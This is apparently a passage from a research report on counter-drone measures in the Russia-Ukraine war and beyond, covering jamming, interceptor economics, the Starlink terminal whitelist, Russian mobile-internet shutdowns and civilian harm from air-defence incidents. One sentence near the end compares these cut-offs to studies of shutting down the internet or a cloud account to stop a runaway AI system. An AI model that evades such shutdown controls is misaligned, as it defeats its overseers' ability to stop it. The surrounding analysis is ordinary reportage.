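Defenders had to stop these drones physically. A soldier told Molloy that demand for hunting shotguns had become "huge", because hitting a small drone at a distance with an assault rifle is nearly impossible. The cable has drawbacks for the attacker. Its heavy spool reduces the weight of explosives a drone can carry, and in the woods of Russia's Kursk region pilots had to fly slowly to avoid snagging the cable, which gave Ukrainian soldiers time to shoot. Used cable also stays on the ground, and so much had piled up around Pokrovsk that vehicles could drive only about 100 metres before it wrapped around their running gear and stopped them.

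The other response to jamming is onboard target guidance, in which a pilot flies the drone towards a target by radio and software steers it over the last stretch. A jammer that protects only the target therefore acts too late, although the drone still needs its radio link for most of the flight. Fully autonomous drones are a further step. One interceptor operator told Molloy in 2026 that every manufacturer was working on fully autonomous interceptors but they were "not there yet".

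Neither change made jamming obsolete. A marketing manager at the counter-drone manufacturer DZYNE said in Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* that most drones in conflict zones still used radio control and satellite navigation in late 2025. DZYNE sells jammers, but the magazine itself judged that jamming had probably stopped more drones than any other method. However, Molloy concludes that radio-controlled drones now use so many more channels that jammers along the front no longer cover the whole range. A soldier with a jammer in 2026 could still stop many drones but could no longer count on it to stop any given one.

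### Long-range drones and false positions

The Shahed is an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds in large numbers under the name Geran. It flies hundreds of kilometres along a stored route and explodes on its target. The basic model has no radio link to a pilot for Ukraine to jam, so Ukraine's electronic warfare has targeted its satellite navigation.

Spoofing forced 50 of 110 drones off course on the night of 1 to 2 December 2024, and some flew into Russia or Belarus, according to an Institute for the Study of War analysis that UNITED24 Media reported. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%* presents the 45% as a rise over two months, but it seems to describe that single night, since 50 out of 110 is 45%. A spoofed armed drone is still armed and has to come down somewhere, which can be in a third country, as with the stray Ukrainian drones in the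 Baltic states.

Russia launched 7,974 drones between 1 March and 12 May 2025, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025). Ukraine shot down at least 4,188 of them, another 2,785 (35%) were "lost", and 999 (12.5%) hit their targets.

The share of launches that ended in a hit rose from about 3% in January and February to 9% in March, 16% in April and almost 19% in October, according to Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. This was partly because Russia fitted better anti-jamming antennas, and partly because some Shaheds now carried a camera and a modem, which let a distant operator watch the video, correct the route and dodge defenders. The camera makes the drone less dependent on satellites, but the modem adds back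 a radio link, which defenders can jam. Steering drones this way also ties up trained operators, which Anokhin suggests may be one reason Russia's monthly launches stopped growing in the second half of 2025.

It is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the equipment. Anokhin also cites the short flight to many targets near the front line or the border, and considers the number of launches the most important factor. Results for individual raids suggest that location matters a lot. In some very large raids deep into Ukraine, only about 5% of the drones hit anything, while in raids of 100 to 200 drones the share could be 40% to 50%. If Russia aimed more drones at cities near the border, the average hit rate would rise even without new antennas.

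American forces in the Middle East had already met the same limit. Between October 2023 and July 2024, eight US bases came under 170 attacks, mostly by drones flying pre-programmed routes, which made them "impervious to jamming", according to Inside Unmanned Systems. The troops stopped two of the first four drones and about 80% of the later ones, mostly by physical means. Several prototype weapons that had easily beaten drones in army tests all failed there. On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three soldiers at a base in Jordan after the defenders detected it but dismissed it as birds or clutter.

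### The return to physical defeat

Ukraine had always shot at Shaheds with guns and missiles, but then cheap interceptor drones arrived. Molloy reports that a Ukrainian unit first brought down a fixed-wing drone with an FPV drone in February 2024. Ukraine built 100,000 interceptors in 2025, and by early 2026 its forces were receiving about 1,500 a day.

*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55% from February to March 2026. The overall interception rate also rose over the months around that increase, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that publishes monthly figures based on Ukrainian Air Force reports. The rate was 81% in December 2025, 89% in April 2026 (Konrad Adenauer Foundation, 2026) and 91.5% in May, according to a later issue.

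The timing fits the growth in interceptors, but nobody has published a breakdown by weapon that would settle the matter. The closest figure comes from Ukraine's 412th Nemesis Brigade, which flies interceptors itself and claims that they bring down one in three of the Russian air targets destroyed over Ukraine. Even if that is right, other weapons brought down the other two-thirds.

Interceptor crews need radar to find targets in darkness or fog, and Molloy reports that results fall sharply without it. Human pilots fly most interceptors, and since March 2026 some have done so from hundreds of kilometres away. These interceptors rely on a communications link, as did the quadcopters that jamming stopped in 2022.

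Russia responded with a faster drone. *From Shahed to Geran* (Bondar and Errera, 2026) describes how Russia has constantly modified the original Iranian design during the war. The newer Geran-4 has a jet engine and uses speed and altitude to evade low-cost interceptors, according to *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026). A Ukrainian military researcher counted only 180 jet-powered drones in all of 2025, according to *Ukraine faces 8x more jet-powered Russian drones than last year* (Defence Blog, 2026). Harasym and colleagues found that Russia launched about 350 in June 2026, 1,500 in July and 2,730 in September.

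Ukraine stopped only about 55% of Russia's jet-powered Shaheds in September, President Volodymyr Zelensky said. In October it stopped 66% of them, compared with 89% of conventional Shaheds, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). In one week in late November, it stopped 77% of jet-powered Shaheds and 91% of other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). On 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said the rate for jet-powered drones was 80% or more (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

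| Period | Who counted | Share stopped | Drones covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March to 12 May 2025 | Institute for Science and International Security | 53% shot down, 35% "lost" | Attack drones and decoys |
| December 2025 | Konrad Adenauer Foundation | 81% | Attack drones and decoys |
| May 2026 | Konrad Adenauer Foundation | 91.5% | All long-range drones |
| September 2026 | President Zelensky | About 55% | Jets only |
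| October 2026 | Armed Forces of Ukraine | 66% of jets, 89% of conventional Shaheds | Shahed types only |
| One week in late November 2026 | Ukrainian General Staff | 77% of jets, 91% of others | All long-range drones |
| 6 December 2026 | Commander-in-chief | At least 80% of jets, 95–100% of conventional Shaheds | Shahed types only |

In October, Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of 6,473 Shaheds, or 75%. If it destroyed 66% of the jets and 89% of the older type, about 60% of the drones must have been jets. Ukraine's results against the older type had hardly changed since the spring. The overall rate fell because Russia had switched most of its launches to jets, which were hard to catch with the cheapest weapon.

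Percentages can also improve while the situation gets worse. According to Vivdych's report, 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones got past the defences in that November week. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation puts the figure for all of May at 634 drones, or about 140 a week. More than twice as many therefore got through in the November week as in an average week in May, even though 77% and 91% both look respectable.

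Ukraine's improvement against jets relied partly on F-16 fighters, an old and expensive method. F-16s account for 40% of the jets brought down, Drapatyi said, and the air force is short of missiles for them. RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap* (2026), a commentary by Robert Tollast, argues that quick redesign matters but that its speed depends on engineering skills built up over years in a country. This seems right for interceptors, because a workshop can change a quadcopter's software or radio in days, but catching a jet requires a different aircraft.

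### What it costs to stop one drone

Weapons that stop Shaheds vary widely in price. Inside Unmanned Systems puts a Shahed at $20,000 to $40,000. Ukrainian interceptors include one that costs $1,150 and the better-known Sting, which costs $2,100. A guided rocket that US fighters carry costs around $30,000, the American Coyote interceptor $100,000 to $200,000, and a Patriot missile several million dollars.

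These prices mean little without the chance of success. Suppose one shot costs *c* and stops the drone with probability *p*, and the defender keeps shooting until the drone is down. This takes 1/*p* shots on average, so:

cost per drone stopped = cost of one shot ÷ chance that the shot succeeds

For example, if a $2,100 interceptor succeeds three times in ten, stopping a drone costs an average of $2,100 ÷ 0.3 = $7,000. If a $1 million missile succeeds 95% of the time, the average is $1,000,000 ÷ 0.95, or about $1.05 million, which is 150 times as much. Both success rates are invented for the example, but the interceptor would have to miss about 499 times out of 500 before the missile became cheaper.

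By the same formula, defending against a $20,000 Shahed with $2,100 interceptors costs less than attacking if more than about one interceptor in ten succeeds. Decoys can raise the defender's costs. According to Anokhin, only about 60% of the drones that Russia launched in late 2025 were attack drones, and the rest were largely meant to distract and exhaust the defenders. If crews cannot tell the difference and shoot at everything, the $7,000 per drone becomes about $11,700 per attack drone, not counting the cost of crews and radar.

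A more serious problem is that the formula only holds if there is time for another shot. Suppose the defender has only one. The drone gets through 70% of the time against the interceptor and 5% of the time against the missile. If *D* is the damage the drone would do, the expected total cost is $2,100 + 0.7*D* for the interceptor and $1,000,000 + 0.05*D* for the missile. The two are equal when *D* is about $1.5 million. The missile is the better choice only above that, for example if the drone is heading for a power station or a block of flats. A faster drone leaves time for fewer shots, so jet-powered drones push defenders back towards expensive weapons even when the cheap ones work some of the time.

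Defenders can run out of missiles as well as money. In the Red Sea, US forces shot down roughly 480 drones launched by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. US forces spent more than a billion dollars on munitions against drones and missiles, including 220 of the navy's costly Standard-series missiles, which left stocks "dangerously low", Inside Unmanned Systems reports. The Houthis hit no warships, but 18% of their attacks struck civilian ships. US Navy doctrine called for firing two missiles at each threat, which raises the chance of a hit and nearly doubles the cost of each interception.

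The Iran war of 2026 then showed that a shortage can spread from one war to another. Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles, which it needs Patriots to stop, fell from an average of 37% in the first quarter to 17% in April. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation thinks the likely reason was heavy use of Patriots in the Iran war. Ukraine's rate for drones barely changed that month, since most of its weapons against them came from other stocks. The price of a missile fired at a drone therefore understates the loss if nothing else can stop the next target.

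### What the counts cannot show

Interception rates are hard to compare mainly because counts treat "lost" drones differently. The Institute for Science and International Security listed them separately in its count for spring 2025, which gives a shoot-down rate of 53%. Anokhin's later table for the same institute counts every drone that did not hit a target as intercepted, which gives 87% for the same weeks. Comparing the 53% with a rate for the following year that used Anokhin's definition would show a huge improvement, but most of it would come from the change of definition.

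Lost drones also disappear for different reasons. On 6 and 7 May 2025 the Ukrainian Air Force reported 187 attack drones and decoys, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). It had shot down 81, and 64 decoys had vanished from radar without causing damage. The other 42 were in neither group. A decoy that runs out of fuel over a field looks the same on radar as an armed drone that spoofing has sent off course. If many of the "lost" drones are decoys, counting them as successes for electronic warfare overstates how many attacks it stopped.

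By 2026 the methods had become even harder to separate. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reported that the Air Force announced on 30 September that it had "shot down or jammed" 84% of jet-powered drones. We can't tell from this how many were jammed. The published figures therefore can't be used to calculate how far the share of drones stopped by electronic warfare has fallen since 2022. Soldiers' and manufacturers' accounts make it clear that electronic warfare has become less reliable, but not by how much.

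The 84% was also a record, in a month when the average was about 55%. Armies announce their good days, so announcements alone give much too favourable a picture. Russia's defence ministry claimed 9,418 Ukrainian drones shot down in May 2026, its highest monthly total of the war, but it didn't say how many Ukraine had launched, so the figure can't be turned into a rate. RUSI estimated in 2026, partly from interviews with Ukrainian officers, that about 10% of Ukraine's long-range drones reach their targets, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Russia's defences may well be about as good, then, as Ukraine's were in May.

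Yet one drone in ten getting through can be enough to damage a refinery or a block of flats. Ukrainian strikes hit at least 15 Russian oil refineries between January and May 2026, and Molloy reports that nearly 40% of Russia's primary refining capacity was out of action. In Ukraine, 95% more civilians were killed in October 2026 than a year earlier, according to the United Nations, although missiles also contributed to the increase.

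## Cutting a network that others also use: Starlink and Russia's mobile internet

If a drone gets its signal from a commercial network, the network's owner can cut the signal from any distance without jamming, but other customers use the same network. In early 2026, Ukraine got the American company SpaceX to disconnect Russian users of Starlink, its satellite internet service, while most Ukrainian users stayed connected. Russia, by contrast, has been switching off mobile internet for whole cities and regions since May 2025, on the grounds that Ukrainian drones may be using it.

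### Russian drones on Starlink

Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian troops in Ukraine tricked into revealing battlefield locations* (2026) reports that Starlink does not work in Russia but covers all of Ukraine within its recognised borders, including the parts Russia occupies. Russian soldiers there used terminals that middlemen had imported through third countries and registered to front men. At first they used the terminals mostly for internet access at the front and to relay video from drones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that by the end of 2025 Russian units were attaching terminals to the drones themselves.

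Starlink terminals gave cheap drones a much longer range. The Molniya normally flies about 30 kilometres. With a terminal on board, its operator could steer it by live video well beyond that, and ordinary jamming had little effect. In January 2026, Russian drones hit vehicles on a major supply highway up to 100 kilometres behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026).

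Ukraine's defence minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, for help. Musk agreed on their first call, according to IntelliNews' *Russia builds Rassvet satellite network to replace lost Starlink access* (2026). The first measure, in place by 31 January, was a speed limit that cut the signal to terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres per hour, The Insider reported. A speed limit is quick to impose because nobody has to find out who owns each terminal, but it also affects anyone using a terminal in a fast car or train.

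The second measure was a whitelist of approved terminals. SpaceX would disconnect every other terminal in Ukraine. Fedorov called this the only technical solution, according to *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The government adopted a resolution, and the ministry ran the scheme with SpaceX. Soldiers registered their terminals through the armed forces' secure system, companies through a government website, and civilians in person at public service centres. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre that follows the region, reports that SpaceX cut off the unregistered terminals on 5 February.

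Nobody had to find the Russian terminals. Ukraine only had to identify its own users, who could come forward and had every reason to.

### Legitimate users who lost their connection

This design treated even legitimate users as hostile until somebody had approved their terminals. The first version of the list contained only terminals that people had submitted by the end of 3 February, the day after Fedorov announced it. Everyone else had to wait up to 48 hours, according to *How to complete Starlink verification* by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

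The ministry's answers to users show some of what went wrong. Russian strikes on the power grid had left most service centres running on backup power, and queues formed early in the morning. The website for companies was not ready. Owners could not check whether their terminal was on the list. When they asked how to appeal against a block, the ministry said this was a security matter and it would give details later.

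The radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to the defence minister, said that the cut-off caused Ukrainian forces no serious problems because the vast majority of users had registered in time. That is plausible, but he was responsible for the matter, and a "vast majority" could still leave out many users. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *White list for Starlink terminals* also warned that even approved terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly.

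### What changed at the front

Russian front-line units reported losing up to 90% of their internet connectivity, according to IntelliNews. Infantry and drone teams suffered most, because command posts further back could use cables or fixed satellite dishes. *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* (The Moscow Times, 2026) cites an Institute for the Study of War estimate that in the last two weeks of February, Ukraine took more territory than it lost for the first time since 2023. Ukrainian media put the recaptured area at up to 300 square kilometres. DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project, also recorded advances but marked the areas as contested rather than liberated.

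The effect on drone attacks seems to have been smaller. A Ukrainian military spokesman said that the attacks fell by as much as 15% on the southern front while the weather was changing and Russian forces were regrouping, according to *Starlink Shutdown Blunts Russia's Newest Battlefield Advantage* (2026). The shutdown may therefore not have caused the whole drop.

A 90% loss of connectivity is consistent with a 15% drop in attacks, since most Russian drones had never used Starlink. Russia mainly lost the ability to steer cheap drones by live video far behind the front. In late February the Institute for the Study of War judged that the block was already weakening attacks on distant supply lines but was unlikely to stop attacks closer to the front.

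Russia's defence ministry said its drone systems still worked and the disruption was limited. Pro-war Russian bloggers with contacts at the front accused the military leadership of misrepresenting the situation. The bloggers are more convincing here than either government because they were reporting bad news about the side they support, although some also wanted to embarrass the generals.

### Substitutes and ways back in

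Russian units went back to older equipment. They linked forward positions with chains of modems, relay stations and Wi-Fi bridges, according to CEPA's *Musk Throttles Russia's Battlefield Communications*. People have to install and maintain each link, and The Moscow Times reported that Ukrainian drones attacked those putting up the antennas.

Russia also deployed terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites, as Beskrestnov described in Khomenko's *Russia Turns to Homegrown Satellite Systems After Starlink Access Cut*. Russia's existing satellite systems have longer delays than Starlink and need larger antennas that use more power, so the terminals are harder to move or hide. Rassvet, a closer equivalent to Starlink, is still at an early stage. Russia launched the first 16 Rassvet satellites on 24 March 2026, The EurAsian Times (2026) reported. OneWeb, Starlink's nearest Western competitor,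 has roughly 600 satellites, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Don't believe in fairy tales*.

Another response was to get terminals onto the list by fraud. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, says two people it caught had registered 76 terminals for Russian intelligence. Ukrainian officials also accused Russian soldiers of blackmailing prisoners' families into registering terminals. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that a fake registration service then tricked Russian soldiers into revealing their positions, and that 31 Ukrainians approached the service offering to help Russians register.

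A false registration does not give Russia lasting access, although the list of registered terminals needs constant maintenance. The Ukrainian military analyst Ivan Stupak told The Moscow Times that SpaceX could still see that a terminal was on the Russian side of the front, whoever had registered it. He expected Ukraine to have about three months, possibly longer, before Russia could deploy a technical solution on a large scale.

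### The same control, used against Ukraine

Ukraine had already learned that SpaceX could refuse it service. In 2022 Musk turned down a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink's coverage to occupied Crimea during an attack on a port there. Starlink had not covered Crimea, and US sanctions would have forbidden it to do so, although some news reports described the refusal as switching off a working service.

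In October 2026, Ukraine lost service it already had. On 14 October, its military reported that drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, were losing their connection above 160 kilometres per hour. The limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres per hour the next day and rose again a day later, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). Ukraine's military terminals had avoided the limits earlier in the year because they had access to Starshield.

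Several Ukrainian operations failed. The restriction also slowed interceptor drones, so it weakened the defence of Ukrainian cities as well as attacks on Russian forces. At the time, the United States was pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian refineries. Two US officials and a Western official said the order came from inside the White House, while a senior US official said the president never made such a request, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). Musk said the military or the president decides any limits on Starshield.

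Ukraine had its access back by about 25 October. It reported new disruption on 11 November, which SpaceX attributed to a technical problem.

The October episode counts against using the whitelist as a model, despite its good results in February. A supplier that can precisely disconnect one side can also disconnect the other, and the customer may not be able to find out who ordered it.

### Russia's mobile-internet shutdowns

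Russia's mobile internet shutdowns began in May 2025, around the Victory Day celebrations in Moscow. They spread quickly after Operation Spiderweb in early June, when Ukraine attacked military airfields with drones launched from trucks deep inside Russia.

Most of the counts come from Na Svyazi, a Russian group that collects and checks users' complaints. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia breaks world record for imposed online blackouts in July* (2025) reports that the group recorded 10 shutdowns from January to April 2025, 69 in May, 662 in June and 2,099 in July. *Mobile Internet Switched Off across Russia Almost 12,000 Times in 2025* (Goble, 2026) gives a total of about 11,900 for the year.

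By comparison, the digital rights group Access Now counted only 296 shutdowns worldwide in 2024, but the two groups probably count different things. In the autumn of 2025 Na Svyazi recorded around 1,700 shutdowns a month in about 56 regions, or almost exactly one per region per day, so it may count a month-long restriction in one region as 30 shutdowns. Russia's shutdowns were extraordinarily widespread by any measure, but these numbers don't show that they were 40 times the world total.

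The research group Top10VPN counted 37,166 hours of outages in Russia in 2025, affecting nearly all of the country's 146 million people, according to The Moscow Times' *Mobile Internet Outages Hit St. Petersburg After Days of Disruptions in Moscow* (2026). A year has 8,760 hours, so this must be the sum of separate outages. If Top10VPN and Na Svyazi counted roughly the same events, the average shutdown lasted about three hours.

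Shutdowns also affected regions far from the front. Omsk, in Siberia, had 20 in June 2025, the most of any region, The Insider reported. In Kamchatka, 7,500 kilometres from Ukraine, the governor restricted mobile internet to protect military sites from drones, according to UNN's *Russia massively restricts mobile internet across the country, citing security*. Moscow had a week of shutdowns in March 2026. On 21 September, 59 regions reported restrictions, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks*.

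### The costs to everyone else

One estimate put the economic damage from the shutdowns in July 2025 at 26 billion roubles (about $290 million). That is less than 180 roubles (roughly $2) per person, which seems low for a month with more than 2,000 shutdowns. The Internet Defence Society, a Russian campaign group, instead estimates the cost per hour offline.

Estimates of this kind usually multiply the length of an outage by the economic activity that normally depends on the connection. This probably overstates some losses, because customers who cannot pay during an outage may pay later, and many people still have Wi-Fi. OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026) puts mobile internet at 50–70% of Russia's data traffic. Multiplying a national hourly cost by Top10VPN's 37,166 hours would greatly overstate the loss, since most of those hours applied to a single region. But estimates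 based on lost business leave out the harm to people who miss a warning or cannot reach help.

Banking and taxi apps stopped working. Taxi drivers had to phone customer support to complete an order, which made trips more expensive, and inspectors on some suburban trains could take only cash. People in rural areas had especially serious problems. Some restrictions also affected phone calls. During a test in central Moscow on 5 and 6 March 2026, phones could make only emergency calls. In Cheboksary that September, residents reported that ordinary calls failed too, so patients could not count on reaching a clinic by phone.

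The most serious harm is that shutdowns block warnings of the drone attacks themselves. Many Russians rely on the messaging service Telegram for these warnings, because the authorities often do not sound sirens. In 2025 Ukrainian drones hit a factory in Izhevsk, killing three people and injuring 35. No siren had sounded, and the mobile shutdown kept residents from seeing warnings on Telegram. Na Svyazi said that the shutdown had not diverted the drones and that a timely warning could have saved the victims. A siren could also have given that warning, but when none sounded, the shutdown left residents without Telegram as a backup.

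### Lists of permitted sites

Russia's remedy was also a whitelist, but of websites rather than users. *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that people can still reach government sites, Russian social media, banks and online marketplaces during a shutdown. In October 2026 the digital ministry was drafting uniform rules for admission to the list, according to CNews' *Власти разрабатывают единые понятные правила, по которым сайты попадут в «белый список»* (2026). That suggests the government expects to need the list for a long time.

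The list makes shutdowns easier to live with, but it has gaps. It includes the emergency ministry's app, yet the Russian cyberlawyer Sarkis Darbinyan told Antoniuk that the app's alerts may not arrive because they pass through Google systems that are not on the list.

### Did drone attacks fall?

The mobile internet shutdowns have not stopped the drone attacks. Russia claimed a record number of shoot-downs in May 2026, a year after the shutdowns began. Darbinyan, a critic of the policy, thinks it "certainly reduces the number of attacks to some extent" but points out that attacks have increased anyway.

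The increase does not prove that shutdowns are useless, because Ukraine was building far more drones and there might have been more damage without the shutdowns. Comparing days with and without shutdowns does not help much either. Officials cut the internet when they expect drones, so days with shutdowns would probably have more attacks even if shutdowns worked. A fair test would compare the share of drones that reached their targets with and without mobile internet, but nobody can do that without launch figures.

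It is unclear whether the drones need the network. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Going dark* (2025) reports that shutting it down can divert some drones and interrupt their video. But Robert Tollast of RUSI said in the institute's *Russians feel strain of Putin's war with mobile internet shutdowns* (2026) that many Ukrainian drones have several ways of navigating, and that Russia has to black out large areas to stop them navigating by the mobile network.

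Meduza's *Mapping Russia's Internet blackouts* (2025) described the drones in the Spiderweb attack, which started the panic, as guided over mobile networks. A critic quoted by The Insider disputed this, saying that military airfields have hardly any mobile coverage. The critic also said that officials had fooled themselves by cutting the internet, seeing no drones, and concluding that the shutdown had worked. Shutdowns probably stop a few drones that depend on a live mobile connection and have little effect on the rest.

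### Defence or censorship

The Russian government tells its critics that the restrictions are a security measure. President Vladimir Putin has linked them to the safety of the regions, and the governor of the region around St Petersburg blamed the threat of drones for restrictions there in July 2026, according to InternetUA's *У Санкт-Петербурзі та Ленінградській області обмежили мобільний інтернет нібито через атаку дронів* (2026). When reporters asked how long the shutdowns would last, an official replied "as needed", according to AP's *Disruptions of cellphone internet links in Russia are spreading*.

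Spiderweb showed that Ukraine could launch drones from a truck almost anywhere in Russia, so shutdowns thousands of kilometres from the front are weaker evidence against the drone explanation than critics often suggest. Darbinyan told AP that the operation had really frightened officials, which fits the tenfold rise in shutdowns that June. A better argument, made by Na Svyazi, is that some regions lost their internet without ever having declared a drone threat.

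The disruption of Telegram is harder to explain as air defence, because blocking one messaging service does not stop a drone from using the mobile network. It also pushes people towards MAX, the state-backed messaging app, which is on the list of permitted services. In March 2026 OSW described the large-scale disruption of Telegram, which has more than 95 million users in Russia, as part of a campaign to cut Russians off from independent information. The Institute for the Study of War has also concluded that the authorities use the drone threat to justify extending their control over information.

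The authorities probably had both motives. Fear of drones explains the timing in 2025, while censorship better explains what they blocked and permitted in 2026. Local officials also have little reason to restore the connection early, because they could easily be blamed if a drone then struck.

### Identified users and everyone

The two governments used similar language for very different measures. Ukraine's list covers terminals, and an approved user gets the whole internet unless the terminal is moving at high speed. Russia's covers websites, so mobile users can reach only the listed sites during a shutdown. Most of the collateral harm in Ukraine came in the first days and shrank as people registered, while in Russia it recurs with every shutdown.

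Ukraine also had an easier problem than Russia. It needed to approve the users of one specialised service, and SpaceX could see where each terminal was and how fast it was moving. Russia's mobile internet has well over a hundred million users, and an attacker's SIM card looks much like anyone else's. A government that cannot tell a network's users apart can only cut the network for everyone, which is also the option considered in studies of shutting down the global internet to stop an AI system. A cloud provider that wants to stop one customer's AI agent is closer to SpaceX's position, if it knows who the customer is.

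## Civil incidents: harm to bystanders and the choice not to act

An internet shutdown harms people across a whole region, whereas firing at a drone mainly endangers people underneath it and aircraft nearby. In several recent cases, the response did more damage than the drone, or there was no hostile drone. In others, the authorities thought that acting against the drone was too dangerous and closed an airport instead.

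### A missile through a roof in Poland

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, more drones flew into Poland than ever before, and the government called for consultations with its NATO allies. Polish F-16 and Dutch F-35 fighters took off to intercept the drones. A missile struck the roof of a house in the village of Wyryki-Wola and its warhead exploded. The blast also damaged neighbouring buildings and two cars, but nobody was hurt, according to hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026).

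Prosecutors eventually established that a missile fired by a Dutch F-35 had hit the house, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026) reported on the first anniversary of the incident. Polish authorities had first said that a drone had probably hit it. A week later, a minister said it was probably a missile from a Polish aircraft, according to Reuters' *Polish missile likely hit house during Russian drone incursion, says minister* (2025). Polish and Dutch jets carry the same types of missile, and the military did not know at first whose had hit the house.

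The prosecutors brought no charges. The operational commander of the Polish armed forces had given the order under procedures meant to protect populated areas from approaching drones. The prosecutors called the damage an "unavoidable collateral consequence" of a rapid response to an immediate threat.

Prosecutors did not say publicly why the missile hit the house. The news site Onet reported in 2025 that a technical fault sent it downwards soon after launch, but their spokesman said only that the explanation may be in the classified part of the decision. The cause matters for future decisions because a random fault is a small risk in any missile launch, while a miss caused by the target being small and slow would be a reason not to fire that type of missile at drones.

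Some evidence supports the second explanation. The jets fired three missiles in the area. Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026) reports that a separate inquiry found missiles had missed their targets and hit a farm plot in Choiny and a forest plot in Krzywowierzba-Kolonia. If those were the other two, none of the three hit a drone, and it was mostly luck that only one landed on a building.

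Investigators in the same inquiry counted more than 30 drones, in 27 places, up from the 21 announced at the time. Most carried no explosives. Rzeczpospolita reports that the investigators lean towards the view that Russia sent the drones to test Polish procedures and to make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles. The prosecutors closed that case too, because they could not identify who had ordered the attack.

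Letting the drones fly on would also have been risky, because nobody could tell from the ground or from a cockpit which ones were unarmed. General Roman Polko told Rzeczpospolita that fighters and their missiles are the wrong tool for this job, but he also said the drones could have gone on to hit an arms factory or blocks of flats in Lublin. Poland needed a less dangerous way to stop them than the fighters the commander had that night.

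### Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243

The deadliest case happened on 25 December 2024. An Embraer 190 with 67 people on board was flying from Baku to Grozny, in the Russian republic of Chechnya, while Russian air defences in the area were responding to Ukrainian drones. The crew reported losing satellite navigation and could not land. Something outside the aircraft then damaged it badly. The plane crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people and injuring the other 29.

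In October 2025 President Putin said that two Russian missiles fired at drones had exploded about ten metres from the airliner. Kazakhstan, which is responsible for the investigation because the crash happened there, has been more cautious. A year after the crash, it reported in its interim findings that "warhead elements" had presumably caused the damage but that it was impossible to establish where the warhead came from, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*.

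These statements are compatible, because investigators with only fragments may be unable to say who made a warhead, while the government whose forces fired it knows. Putin also had no obvious reason to invent an admission that exposed Russia to claims for compensation. Петрова (2026) reported in *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL* that the two governments announced a settlement in April 2026. Kazakhstan's investigation was still open two weeks later, according to Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation* (2026).

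The airliner was still on its way to an airport where defenders were using missiles. The people on board had nothing to do with the drones, and the defenders were not aiming at them. Closing the airspace earlier would have caused some delays and diversions.

### A laser, a balloon and a friendly drone in Texas

American officials did close the airspace around El Paso, a Texas city of nearly 700,000 people on the Mexican border, at 11:30 pm on 10 February 2026. The FAA's ban on all flights was supposed to last ten days, but the agency lifted it after about eight hours, according to DroneXL (2026). The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that airlines cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures. The ban even covered medical evacuation flights, some of which had to divert to Las Cruces, 45 miles away.

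Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that the military and the FAA had halted an incursion by Mexican drug cartels' drones. Officials who spoke anonymously said instead that the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection use a military anti-drone laser near the Fort Bliss army base. They said nobody had coordinated this with the FAA, which closed the airspace to protect airliners.

The target seems not to have been a drone. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a US official told NPR the border agency had shot down what now appeared to be a party balloon. A later Associated Press report, *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), says instead that the laser did not hit a target, so in neither account did it bring down a cartel drone.

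Two weeks later, about 50 miles away near Fort Hancock, the military used a laser on a drone it considered threatening. The target was a real drone this time, but it belonged to Customs and Border Protection. Shepardson (2026), in *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico*, dates the shot to 25 February. The FAA closed more airspace, this time without affecting commercial flights. No one was hurt in either incident.

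The agencies still disagreed about who should have done what. Senator Tammy Duckworth (2026) asked three inspectors general to investigate, writing that the FAA said it couldn't assess safety because the Pentagon hadn't supplied the necessary data. A Pentagon nominee told the Senate that the two agencies had coordinated for 14 months and that the law did not require the FAA's approval. Duckworth pointed out that the same law requires a joint assessment of the risk to the airspace before the military acts. In a closed briefing, the head of the FAA said "it was not well coordinated". In June, a New Mexico congressman was still trying to get a report on the closure from the Pentagon (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report*).

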